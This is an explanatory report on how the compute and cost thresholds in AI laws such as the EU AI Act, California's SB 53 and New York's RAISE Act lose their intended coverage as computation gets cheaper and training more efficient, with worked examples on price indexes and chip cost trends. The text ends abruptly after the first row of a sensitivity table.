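# How quickly dollar and compute thresholds in AI rules erode as training gets cheaper

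## What the thresholds are and what it means for one to erode

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply only to very large models, and most of them define "large" by the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on that total, set at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Some bills have instead, or also, used a cost threshold, which is a cutoff based on the dollar cost of the same computation. Both kinds of threshold stay fixed until someone amends them, while chip prices and training methods change. Erosion is the resulting change in which models and developers a rule covers, even though its text stays the same.

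### What training compute measures

To train a model, a developer runs a large quantity of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, could perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. By the same arithmetic, 10^26 operations would keep about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's peak speed, a share called utilisation, so they need more chips or more time. People often confuse FLOP, a count of operations, with FLOP per second, which is a speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

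Heim and Koessler give six reasons for counting training operations rather than testing what a model can do. First, compute tracks capability. Regularities known as scaling laws link more training compute to lower prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable, including of doing harm. Second, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Third, a developer can calculate it easily. Fourth, the developer can estimate it before training begins. Fifth, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Sixth, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. Both papers therefore treat the threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny without settling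 whether they are dangerous.

Operations are as easy to count in one year as in another, but the capability gained per FLOP and the number of FLOP a dollar buys both change over time. Thresholds erode as these two rates change and training runs get larger.

Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts toward a threshold. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model by fine-tuning it on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1% more computation. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also points to a cumulative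 count, and adds the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

### The rules and their numbers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use that figure as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The EU set its main threshold ten times lower. Heim and Koessler found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a pace that would cover the gap between the two thresholds in about twenty months.

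| Rule | Line | Dates | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Commission guidelines, 2025 | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 FLOP, or official designation | Adopted June 2024 | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
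| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million; for fine-tuned versions, at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | Passed the legislature in 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | Signed 29 September 2025 | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 10^26 operations and $100 million; or, for distilled models, $5 million | Passed June 2025 | Replaced by amendment |
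| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Signed December 2025, then amended | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, in a framework similar to SB 53 | Approved 2026 | Enacted |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by presidential decree | In force since January 2026 | In force |

The lower EU figure, 10^23, indicates which models count as general-purpose. It comes from European Commission guidelines and does not appear in the Act. Providers of general-purpose models must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

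SB 53 has its own tiers, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report for each model above that threshold. A developer that also crosses the revenue threshold must write, publish and follow a full framework for managing catastrophic risk.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with enacted frontier laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's SB 53. Illinois went further by requiring third-party evaluation.

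More changes may follow. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and compulsory independent testing. These are only proposals, so SB 53's thresholds still stand. In Washington, a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 was circulating by October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributes the draft to Anthropic and objects that it would eventually cover much smaller startups.

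### Compute lines, cost lines and combinations of the two

A compute line and a cost line drift in opposite directions when computation gets cheaper. Write *p* for price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, and *e* for algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, so that *e* = 10 means that a given capability needs a tenth of the compute it once did. Then:

- A compute line of *C* operations costs *C / p* dollars to reach. A model at the line has an effective compute of *C × e*: it performs like a base-year model trained with that many operations.
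- A cost line of *D* dollars lies at *D × p* operations, and a model at the line has an effective compute of *D × p × e*.

Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in the base year, and that some years later computation costs a quarter as much and training methods are ten times as efficient. These are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. Reaching the 10^26 threshold now costs only $25 million, so more developers can afford to cross it. The $100 million threshold now corresponds to 4 × 10^26 operations, so a developer can train a considerably larger model without reaching it. Capability has risen at both thresholds, but by different amounts. Effective compute is ten times the base-year level at the compute threshold and forty times at the cost threshold, because $100 million now buys four times as many operations and each is used ten times as efficiently.

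A rule can also combine a compute threshold with a dollar threshold, covering either models that cross both (an "and" test) or models that cross at least one (an "or" test). SB 1047 used an "and" test with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and assessed the cost at market prices for computing. The two thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Above that price, every run over 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the dollar threshold has no effect. Below it, the dollar threshold determines which models are covered. At 25 cents, the price in the example above, a developer could train with up to 4 × 10^26 operations and stay outside the rule. If the bill had used "or" with the same numbers, the compute threshold would determine coverage instead, and a $25 million run would be enough to bring a developer in. So as prices fall, an "and" test exempts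 ever larger models, though it keeps small developers outside the rule. An "or" test continues to cover the large models but starts to cover small developers too.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined compute and dollar thresholds. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, or distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one) that cost at least $5 million. CSIS links the distillation provision to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that purportedly cost only $6 million, and points out that the provision would not have covered a small, powerful model made with another technique. New York dropped both the provision and the $100 million condition.

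The Californian and New York tests no longer include training cost, but they still include a condition on company revenue. That condition is a sensible way to keep heavy duties off small firms, but it doesn't cover large firms whose models fall below the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under SB 53 for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The EU's rule is more useful in this respect because officials can designate a model that falls below its compute threshold.

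### Three things that can drift

Arguments about whether a threshold is out of date often run together three questions with separate answers.

One way to measure erosion is to count the models and developers the rule covers. In May 2026, CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, reported three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The three came from two companies, xAI and OpenAI, so models and developers need separate counts. Cheaper computation tends to raise both counts, and the newly covered developers are likely to be less wealthy than the firms the legislature had in mind.

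A second question is whether the thresholds cover the leading models. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, and expected other major laboratories to cross the line soon. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic's largest models may still have crossed the line, which would make the company a frontier developer. Even so, SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a model under the line needs none, whoever made it.

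Reinforcement learning, which California includes in its count, apparently does not push those models back over the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure already covers training after the main run. Outside estimates can be unreliable. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov says he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but now thinks that several of them fell below 10^26. An error of that size is enough for a public count to put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold.

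The capability of a model just under the threshold depends mainly on algorithmic efficiency, and it can rise even if the list of covered models never changes. DeepSeek is the usual example. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. That finding concerns weak safeguards more than raw ability, so it shows that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but not how fast capability below the threshold is growing. The Claude disclosure is better evidence of that growth because it concerns models at or near the best available.

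A fixed compute threshold can cover too many small developers and miss capable models at the same time. In the earlier example, computation has become four times cheaper and the best methods ten times more efficient. A small company spends $30 million on 1.2 × 10^26 operations, using the methods of the base year. It crosses the threshold, although its model is no better than lawmakers would have expected at that size. A rival spends $20 million on 8 × 10^25 operations and uses the newest methods. Its effective compute is 8 × 10^26, more than six times that of the first company's model, but it stays outside the rule. Both results can occur without evasion and with a well-chosen starting number, because the number of operations no longer tracks money or capability as it once did. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise predicts that SB 53's static threshold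 will miss powerful models trained with less compute while still flagging older, inefficient ones.

On 30 November 2026, Sacks argued that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers because it is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most models from Anthropic, a leading developer, fall below even 10^26 FLOP. This weakens Sacks's comparison, at least for Anthropic, since most of its models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The concern about small firms still stands, because it depends on what 10^25 operations cost and not on how large the leaders' models are.

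Heim and Koessler observe that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, since more capable models fall beneath it, and also a reason to raise it, since developers with fewer resources come within its scope. Moving the threshold does not resolve this conflict, because lowering it would bring back some of the capable models but also cover more small developers, while raising it would exempt more of both. Heim and Koessler also give a reason to raise it that is unrelated to prices, which is that regulators may learn that models of a given size pose little risk.

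## How a price index for AI training is built

Thresholds erode as developers get more operations per dollar and more capability per operation, and both rates have to be estimated from data. Even the first is hard to read off a price list, because the chips change every year. A developer who paid $30,000 for a chip last year may pay $40,000 for this year's model and still pay less per operation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has the same difficulty with any product that changes, and describes the task as estimating how much of a price change reflects quality and how much is pure price. The usual tool is a price index, which tracks the price of a defined good over time while holding its quality as constant as possible. Economists have built such indexes for computers since the 1950s, and most of their disagreements also apply to AI chips.

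### Two chips, three answers

Suppose the only chip on sale in year 1 is chip A, which costs $30,000 and does one unit of work. In year 2, chip A costs $27,000, and a new chip B goes on sale for $40,000 and does 2.5 units.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average list price | $30,000 | $33,500 | +12% |
| Matched model (chip A only) | $30,000 | $27,000 | −10% |
| Best price per unit of work | $30,000 | $16,000 | −47% |

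The average price rises only because a bigger chip has joined the list. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) show that an average selling price measures inflation reliably only when the goods are truly alike. In their data on notebook computers, average prices rose because buyers moved to better models.

A matched-model index avoids this by comparing each product only with itself. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes the method as following identical products, unchanged in quantity and quality, through time. Here the index can follow only chip A, because chip B has no year-1 price. The method works well when old products have to compete with new ones. If competition from chip B had forced the seller of chip A to cut its price to $16,000, the index would have fallen by the full 47%. But the seller cut the price by only 10%, so the index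 falls by only 10% and leaves out the saving from switching to chip B.

The 47% figure applies to a buyer who wants the most work for the money, as a developer planning a training run near a legal threshold usually does.

### Weights and chains

An index of many products needs weights, and the standard formulas differ in whose purchases supply them. Write *P* for price and *Q* for quantity, with the year as a subscript:

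- Laspeyres = Σ*P*₂*Q*₁ / Σ*P*₁*Q*₁, which prices the year-1 basket in both years.
- Paasche = Σ*P*₂*Q*₂ / Σ*P*₁*Q*₂, which prices the year-2 basket in both years.
- Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche).

The year-1 basket held only chip A, so the Laspeyres index is 0.90, a fall of 10%. The Paasche index also needs a year-1 price for chip B, which has to be invented. The natural choice is $75,000, or 2.5 times the price of chip A. If buyers in year 2 take nine of chip B for every chip A, they pay $387,000 for ten chips that would have cost $705,000 at year-1 prices. The Paasche index is then 0.55, a fall of 45%, and the Fisher index is 0.70, a fall of 30%. Nearly all of the difference between these two indexes and the Laspeyres index comes from the invented price.

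A chained index compares each year only with the year before and multiplies the results together. A new product can enter once it has prices for two consecutive years, but the index still leaves out the gain from its arrival. Suppose chip A disappears in year 3 and chip B falls to $36,000. Each link of a matched-model chain shows a 10% fall, so the index falls 19% over the two years, to 0.81. Over the same period, the lowest price per unit of work falls 52%, from $30,000 to $14,400.

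Chaining can also err the other way. In *When Do Chained Deflators for IT Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2026) compared chained indexes with a multilateral index, which estimates all periods together. The chained indexes overstated quality growth in nine of the twelve categories of goods.

### Hedonic regression

Hedonic regression uses market prices to estimate what each feature of a product is worth, so that a new product no longer needs a price from the year before. The usual form is

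ln *P*ᵢₜ = α + Σₖ βₖ*X*ₖᵢₜ + δ*D*ₜ + εᵢₜ

where *P*ᵢₜ is the price of chip *i* in period *t*. Each *X* is a feature such as speed or memory, usually in logarithms, and its β is the premium buyers pay for it. *D* is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, and ε is whatever the features leave unexplained. The coefficient δ then measures how the price of a chip with given features changed between the periods. The change in percentage terms is *e*^δ − 1, so a δ of −0.5 means a fall of 39%. Converting logarithms back to prices introduces a small bias. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) explains, the agency now corrects for it by multiplying *e*^δ by the mean of *e*^ε in the second period over its mean in the first.

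On the three prices in the example, with work as the only feature, the regression gives the same answer as the matched-model method, −10%. Chip A is the only chip on sale in both years, so its price cut determines δ, and the regression attributes chip B's higher price to its speed. If a statistician instead assumes that price should rise in proportion to work, the estimate becomes −31%. Also dropping chip A from year 2, on the grounds that few people still buy it, gives −47%. Three prices are far too few for a real regression, but economists with hundreds of prices have also argued about how to value quality and whether to keep old products in the sample.

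### Why official processor prices looked flat

According to the US Producer Price Index (PPI), which used matched models, the price of microprocessors fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Chips were still improving quickly. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, traced the slower decline to the way Intel, the dominant maker, posted its prices. Every desktop processor that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

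Intel may have stopped cutting prices on older chips, or it may have given large customers discounts that its price list left out. Byrne and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell which, because Intel does not release what buyers pay for each chip. In both cases a matched-model index comes out nearly flat, because it averages changes in the list prices of individual chips, which had nearly stopped changing.

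Their own index measured a chip's quality only by its score on SPEC, an industry suite of standard computing tasks. To limit the influence of stale list prices, they kept only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. Prices fell 42% a year from 2000 to 2004, 46% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, with no slowdown. The 2010–11 coefficient of −1.03, a fall of 64%, contributes heavily to the last figure.

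The estimate depends heavily on the quality measure. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the SPEC score with seven technical features, such as clock speed and the number of cores, the estimated fall in prices for 2009–13 shrank to 14% a year. Their explanation is that clock speeds stopped rising after 2004, because faster chips ran too hot, while Intel raised performance by other means. A regression that relies on clock speed therefore shows little improvement.

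The Bureau's economists were not persuaded. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, rebuilt the SPEC index and got a similar result, a fall of 45% a year. They then tried all 512 combinations of nine quality measures. The index fell 14% a year on average, and the original specification gave the steepest fall.

| How the index holds quality constant | Estimate by | Change a year, 2009–13 |
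|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Official PPI | −6% |
| SPEC score for single tasks | Byrne and colleagues | −42% |
| The same, rebuilt | Sawyer and So | −45% |
| SPEC score for many tasks at once | Sawyer and So | −30% |
| Seven technical features | Byrne and colleagues | −14% |
| Two SPEC scores and seven features | Sawyer and So | −9% |
| Average of 512 specifications | Sawyer and So | −14% |

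Sawyer and So have a good case against the single-task score. They cite two processors with nearly the same score, one priced at $117 and the other at $999. The expensive one has eight cores and the cheap one has two, so it does far more when many tasks run together, and a benchmark for single tasks hardly registers that. (Byrne and colleagues reported that using the many-task score made very little difference to their results, which is hard to square with the drop to 30%.)

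Their other argument, that the larger models fit the data better, is weaker. A model can closely fit the price differences between chips at a given date and still misjudge how prices change between dates. The nine-variable model also implies that, other things equal, buyers pay less for a chip with a higher single-task score, which is implausible and is the kind of result a regression produces when its variables are strongly correlated. Both sides agree that the official index had understated the fall, but the size of the error is still unsettled.

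The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted hedonic regression for desktop processors in January 2018, choosing the variables each quarter by how well they predict prices left out of the estimation. Applied to 2009–17, this method shows prices falling by about 11% a year. But the quarterly estimates are noisy. *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) gives the first as a rise of 0.7%, based on 81 observations, with a standard error of about six percentage points, so the data were also consistent with a 10% fall. A legal threshold tied to a single quarter's estimate would move partly at random.

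### Pricing the work instead of the machine

Another approach is to price the service a machine provides rather than its features. Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, applied this to lighting, because illumination is the same service whether it comes from a candle or an electric bulb. He found that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800, because they tracked the prices of lamps and fuels and missed most of the gain each time one technology replaced another.

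In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus did the same for computation, using data on 253 devices. His unit was the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty. The inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. He reports logarithmic rates of decline of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that, equivalent to ordinary annual falls of 31% and 47%. The ordinary rates are comparable with the processor figures.

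No single measure of performance covers the whole period, so Nordhaus linked a series of them, from addition time for early calculators to SPEC scores for modern PCs. Linking them introduces error. When he compared two benchmarks on the same 30 computers over the same eleven months, performance per dollar grew at an annual rate of 38% on one and 24% on the other. To convert each machine's purchase price into a cost per computation, he assumed a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He notes that errors of 10 or 20% in such figures hardly matter against the total improvement. They matter more for a threshold, where the question is usually how much it has eroded in two or three years.

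A compute threshold counts operations, so an index of the cost of reaching it should measure dollars per operation. This does not require estimating what buyers will pay for memory or cores, though those features still matter indirectly. A chip with too little memory or slow connections to other chips spends much of its time waiting for data, which lowers its utilisation. An index based on rated speed will therefore overstate progress if memory and networking improve more slowly than arithmetic speed. Such an index will also depend on number format, since many chips run faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers.

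### Rented computation

Many developers rent computing power rather than buy chips. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021) collected the list prices that Amazon Web Services had posted since 2009 for renting virtual machines, and ran a hedonic regression on each pair of neighbouring quarters. The quality-adjusted price of computing fell by an average of 6.9% a year up to the end of 2016. This is far below the 42% that the SPEC index gives for processors and lower than most of the other estimates, partly because rent also pays for buildings, electricity, staff and profit.

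Rents also move in steps. Amazon changed nothing in most quarters, but in early 2014, as Microsoft began posting its own cloud prices, the index dropped 28% in one quarter. Amazon had replaced most of its machines with much better ones at roughly the same posted prices, so the raw price list does not show the fall. The index declined by an average of 5.1% a year up to the end of 2013 and 10.5% a year from 2014 to 2016. Byrne and colleagues suspect competition explains the change, which would mean rents can stay high for years while hardware improves, then fall suddenly.

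For Amazon's storage service, a simple matched-model index was enough, with no regression, because a terabyte of storage is much the same product from year to year. The index fell about 17% a year.

Their computing index covers only "on-demand" rentals, which a customer can start at any time without a commitment, so it understates how fast prices fall for customers while they are switching to cheaper reserved capacity. It also gives popular and obsolete machines equal weight, because Amazon does not publish how much it sells of each. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for both cloud services and newer types of chip, and finds that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

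Official statistics have also begun to cover cloud services. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, notes that Sawyer and a colleague, O'Bryan, estimated hedonic models for cloud services in the Producer Price Index in 2023. The Bureau's 2024 notice lists hedonic models for desktop, notebook and server microprocessors but does not mention the graphics processors used to train most large AI models.

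Economists have studied the price of using AI models more than the price of training them, and have encountered the same problem as with Intel. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares several indexes of list prices from February 2024 to October 2026. With capability, speed and other features held constant, prices fell about 70% a year. A matched-model index fell only 14% a year, because providers rarely cut the price of an existing model and customers switch to a better one instead. When weighted by use, the matched-model index rose about 11% a year, because two popular models went up from their promotional launch prices. An OECD index, also cited in *The Price of Intelligence*, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025 after adjustment for quality.

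### Three indexes for AI training

"The price of AI training" can mean three things, each with its own index.

| Index | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per FLOP on purchased chips | Price of a chip divided by the operations it performs over its working life | What does a run of a given size cost a developer that owns its hardware? |
| Price per FLOP rented | Hourly rent divided by the operations performed in an hour | What does the same run cost a developer without a data centre? |
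| Price of training to a fixed capability | Cost of the cheapest run that reaches a set level of performance | How much money does a developer need to obtain a given capability? |

For purchased chips, the research group Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid for them. In the two-chip example, with nine of chip B sold for every chip A, this gives 23.5 units of work for $387,000, or about $16,500 per unit, down 45%. This matches the Paasche figure because both calculations count one chip B as 2.5 of chip A. It is slightly higher than the best available price because some buyers still choose the worse chip. Epoch AI also adjusts spending for consumer-price inflation. That suits a study of technical progress, but the unadjusted price is the right one for a threshold written in plain dollars.

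Converting hardware performance per dollar into a cost per operation requires assumptions about how long the chip lasts and what share of its rated speed it achieves. For example, a $30,000 chip rated at 10^15 operations a second might run at 40% of that speed for four years. It would perform about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 1.7 × 10^18 for each dollar of its price, before electricity, networking and buildings. If the owner replaced it after two years, it would perform half as many operations per dollar. These assumptions affect the level of the index much more than its trend, provided they stay the same from year to year.

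The rental index better shows whether a compute threshold is starting to cover small companies, because most of them would rent their computing power. It can also matter legally. California's SB 1047 used a market-price test, so a laboratory with its own data centres could have crossed the $100 million threshold on a run that cost it much less.

The fixed-capability index reflects both cheaper computation and better methods. The price of a given capability is proportional to 1 / (*p* × *e*), so in the earlier example it falls to a fortieth, while the price of an operation falls only to a quarter. An instruction to "adjust the threshold for falling prices" could refer to either price. Lawmakers would lower a $100 million threshold to $25 million to keep it at the same number of operations, or to $2.5 million to keep it at the same capability.

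A price index for AI can fall much faster if it adjusts for quality. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that in the US in 2024 and 2025, spending on AI computation grew by over 140% a year, raw computing capacity by over 200%, and AI output adjusted for quality by over 2,000%. Dividing spending by capacity implies that raw computation became roughly 20% cheaper each year, while dividing spending by quality-adjusted output implies that the price of that output fell by nearly 90% a year. These price declines are rough because the growth rates are rounded and the output figure covers running models as well as training them.

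The fixed-capability index is the closest to what a safety law is about, but it is also the hardest to build. An index for a threshold only has to track the cheapest way to reach one level of performance, whereas one for the national accounts has to cover the whole market, from the cheapest models to the best. But if no model had reached that level in the base year, there is no base price, as with chip B, and this time there is no obvious way to estimate one. The capabilities that worry legislators most are often ones that no model had when the law was passed, so the index can only start once a developer has trained a model that has them.

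## How much more computation a dollar of chips buys each year

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the hardware cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold halves every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the estimate is 45%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still shows the 49% figure.

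### The trend and its history

The estimate covers 24 chips from six makers between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to the twelve quarterly averages.

Computation per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. A regulator reviewing a threshold in mid-2024 would have seen hardly any change in the cost of computation, but that cost more than halved over the next eighteen months.

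Because those twelve quarters contain only one change of generation, the older and longer estimates are still useful.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023 | 32-bit operations per dollar, 33 chips | 39% |
| Rahman, 2024 | Performance per dollar of leading chips | About 30% |
| Epoch AI overview, November 2026 | Performance per dollar across generations since the early 2010s | About 32% |
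| Epoch AI sales series | Average over all chips sold, 2023–25 | 49% |

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives the oldest figure. It spreads each chip's release price over two years of use. For chips without a clear release price, such as Google's, it starts from the cloud rental price and assumes that 40% of that is profit. Its confidence interval, converted to annual rates, is 27% to 54%, which overlaps with the newest one. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) reports a slower rate, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, or about 32% a year. For a projection over a decade, 30 to 40% a year is a safer assumption than 49%.

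### Faster chips and shorter numbers

Part of the gain comes from chips that do the same kind of arithmetic faster. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance per chip, measured in 16-bit operations, has grown 36% a year. Epoch AI's overview gives a growth rate of about 60% a year since 2015, which appears to include the switch to new number formats. If so, shorter formats and the circuits built for them added roughly 18% a year, although the two estimates use different samples.

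A number format is the pattern of bits that a chip uses to store a number. A 16-bit number is less precise than a 32-bit one, but the circuits that multiply it are smaller and the chip has fewer bits to move. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. An H100, for example, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that chips were on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Some of this speedup came from tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices.

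Gains from smaller number formats cannot continue for long. The common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

The 49% estimate depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 costs about $43,000 and its B200 about $37,000, and the two are equally fast at 8 bits, according to Epoch AI's sales data. In the price-performance series, however, the B300 delivers about a third more computation per dollar, probably because it is about one and a half times as fast at 4 bits and the series appears to rate each chip at its best format. Rating the B300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the trend to about 40% a year. That figure is probably a better guide to training costs, since major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

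Peak speed also matters less if a chip has to wait for data. Up to 2023, the memory capacity and memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled only about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. PCIe, the standard connection between chips, also improved slowly. It carried only four times as much data in 2023 as in 2011, so Nvidia and Google built faster links of their own.

Chip makers have since caught up on memory capacity, at extra cost. The B200 has 2.4 times the memory of an H100 and about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured to account for memory and communication, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. That measure concerns running models rather than training them, but it suggests that arithmetic speed is no longer growing faster than memory and communication.

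Chips have run at about 20% to 70% of their peak speed during training, depending on the size of the model and how the developer divides the work among them. A developer that raises this utilisation from 30% to 40% gets a third more computation from the same hardware, which is most of the gain from a year's progress in chips.

### How laws count short numbers

The EU's AI Act counts any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers, and California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". Neither definition mentions the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. IFP, a US think tank, notes that US export controls on chips instead set limits in total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, and Epoch AI's price-performance series uses it too.

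Suppose two developers train the same model on the same data, one with 16-bit numbers and the other with 8-bit numbers. Both perform the same number of operations, so both fall on the same side of a compute threshold, but the second pays roughly half as much. If the law weighted operations by bits, the second run would count for half as much, and a model of nearly the same ability could escape the rule. Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, therefore works better for a threshold meant to track capability.

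When a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, the cost of reaching the threshold falls faster than the 49% series implies. The series counts two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, so it leaves out the doubling the developer gains from the switch. If hardware improves by 40% a year and the developer makes the switch over two years, a dollar buys almost four times as many operations that count toward the legal threshold, rather than about twice as many. The extra doubling happens only once for each halving of precision.

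### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

A developer that owns its hardware pays for much more than chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the hardware and energy costs of 41 leading models. On average, chips made up 44% of the total, the rest of the servers 29% and the network between servers 17%, which leaves about 10% for energy.

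The cost of owned computation is:

Cost per useful FLOP = (*K* × *R* + *M*) / (*S* × *U* × *T*)

- *K* is the purchase price of one chip plus its share of the servers, network and buildings.
- *R* is the capital recovery factor, the share of that price to charge to each year. With a discount rate *d* and a life of *L* years, *R* = *d* / (1 − (1 + *d*)^−*L*).
- *M* is the yearly running cost per chip, including power, maintenance and staff.
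- *S* is the chip's peak speed in the number format used, *U* is utilisation and *T* is the number of seconds a year that the chip spends training.

Buildings outlast chips, so a careful calculation uses a separate *R* for each. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings in its model of a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Blackwell chips. The modelled site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including roughly $600 million for electricity at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour.

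A B200 has a rated power of 1,200 watts, and a whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The site would therefore hold roughly half a million chips, each costing about $17,000 a year. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a chip that trained all year would perform about 6.3 × 10^22 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $27 million, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

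| Assumption changed | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | $27 million |
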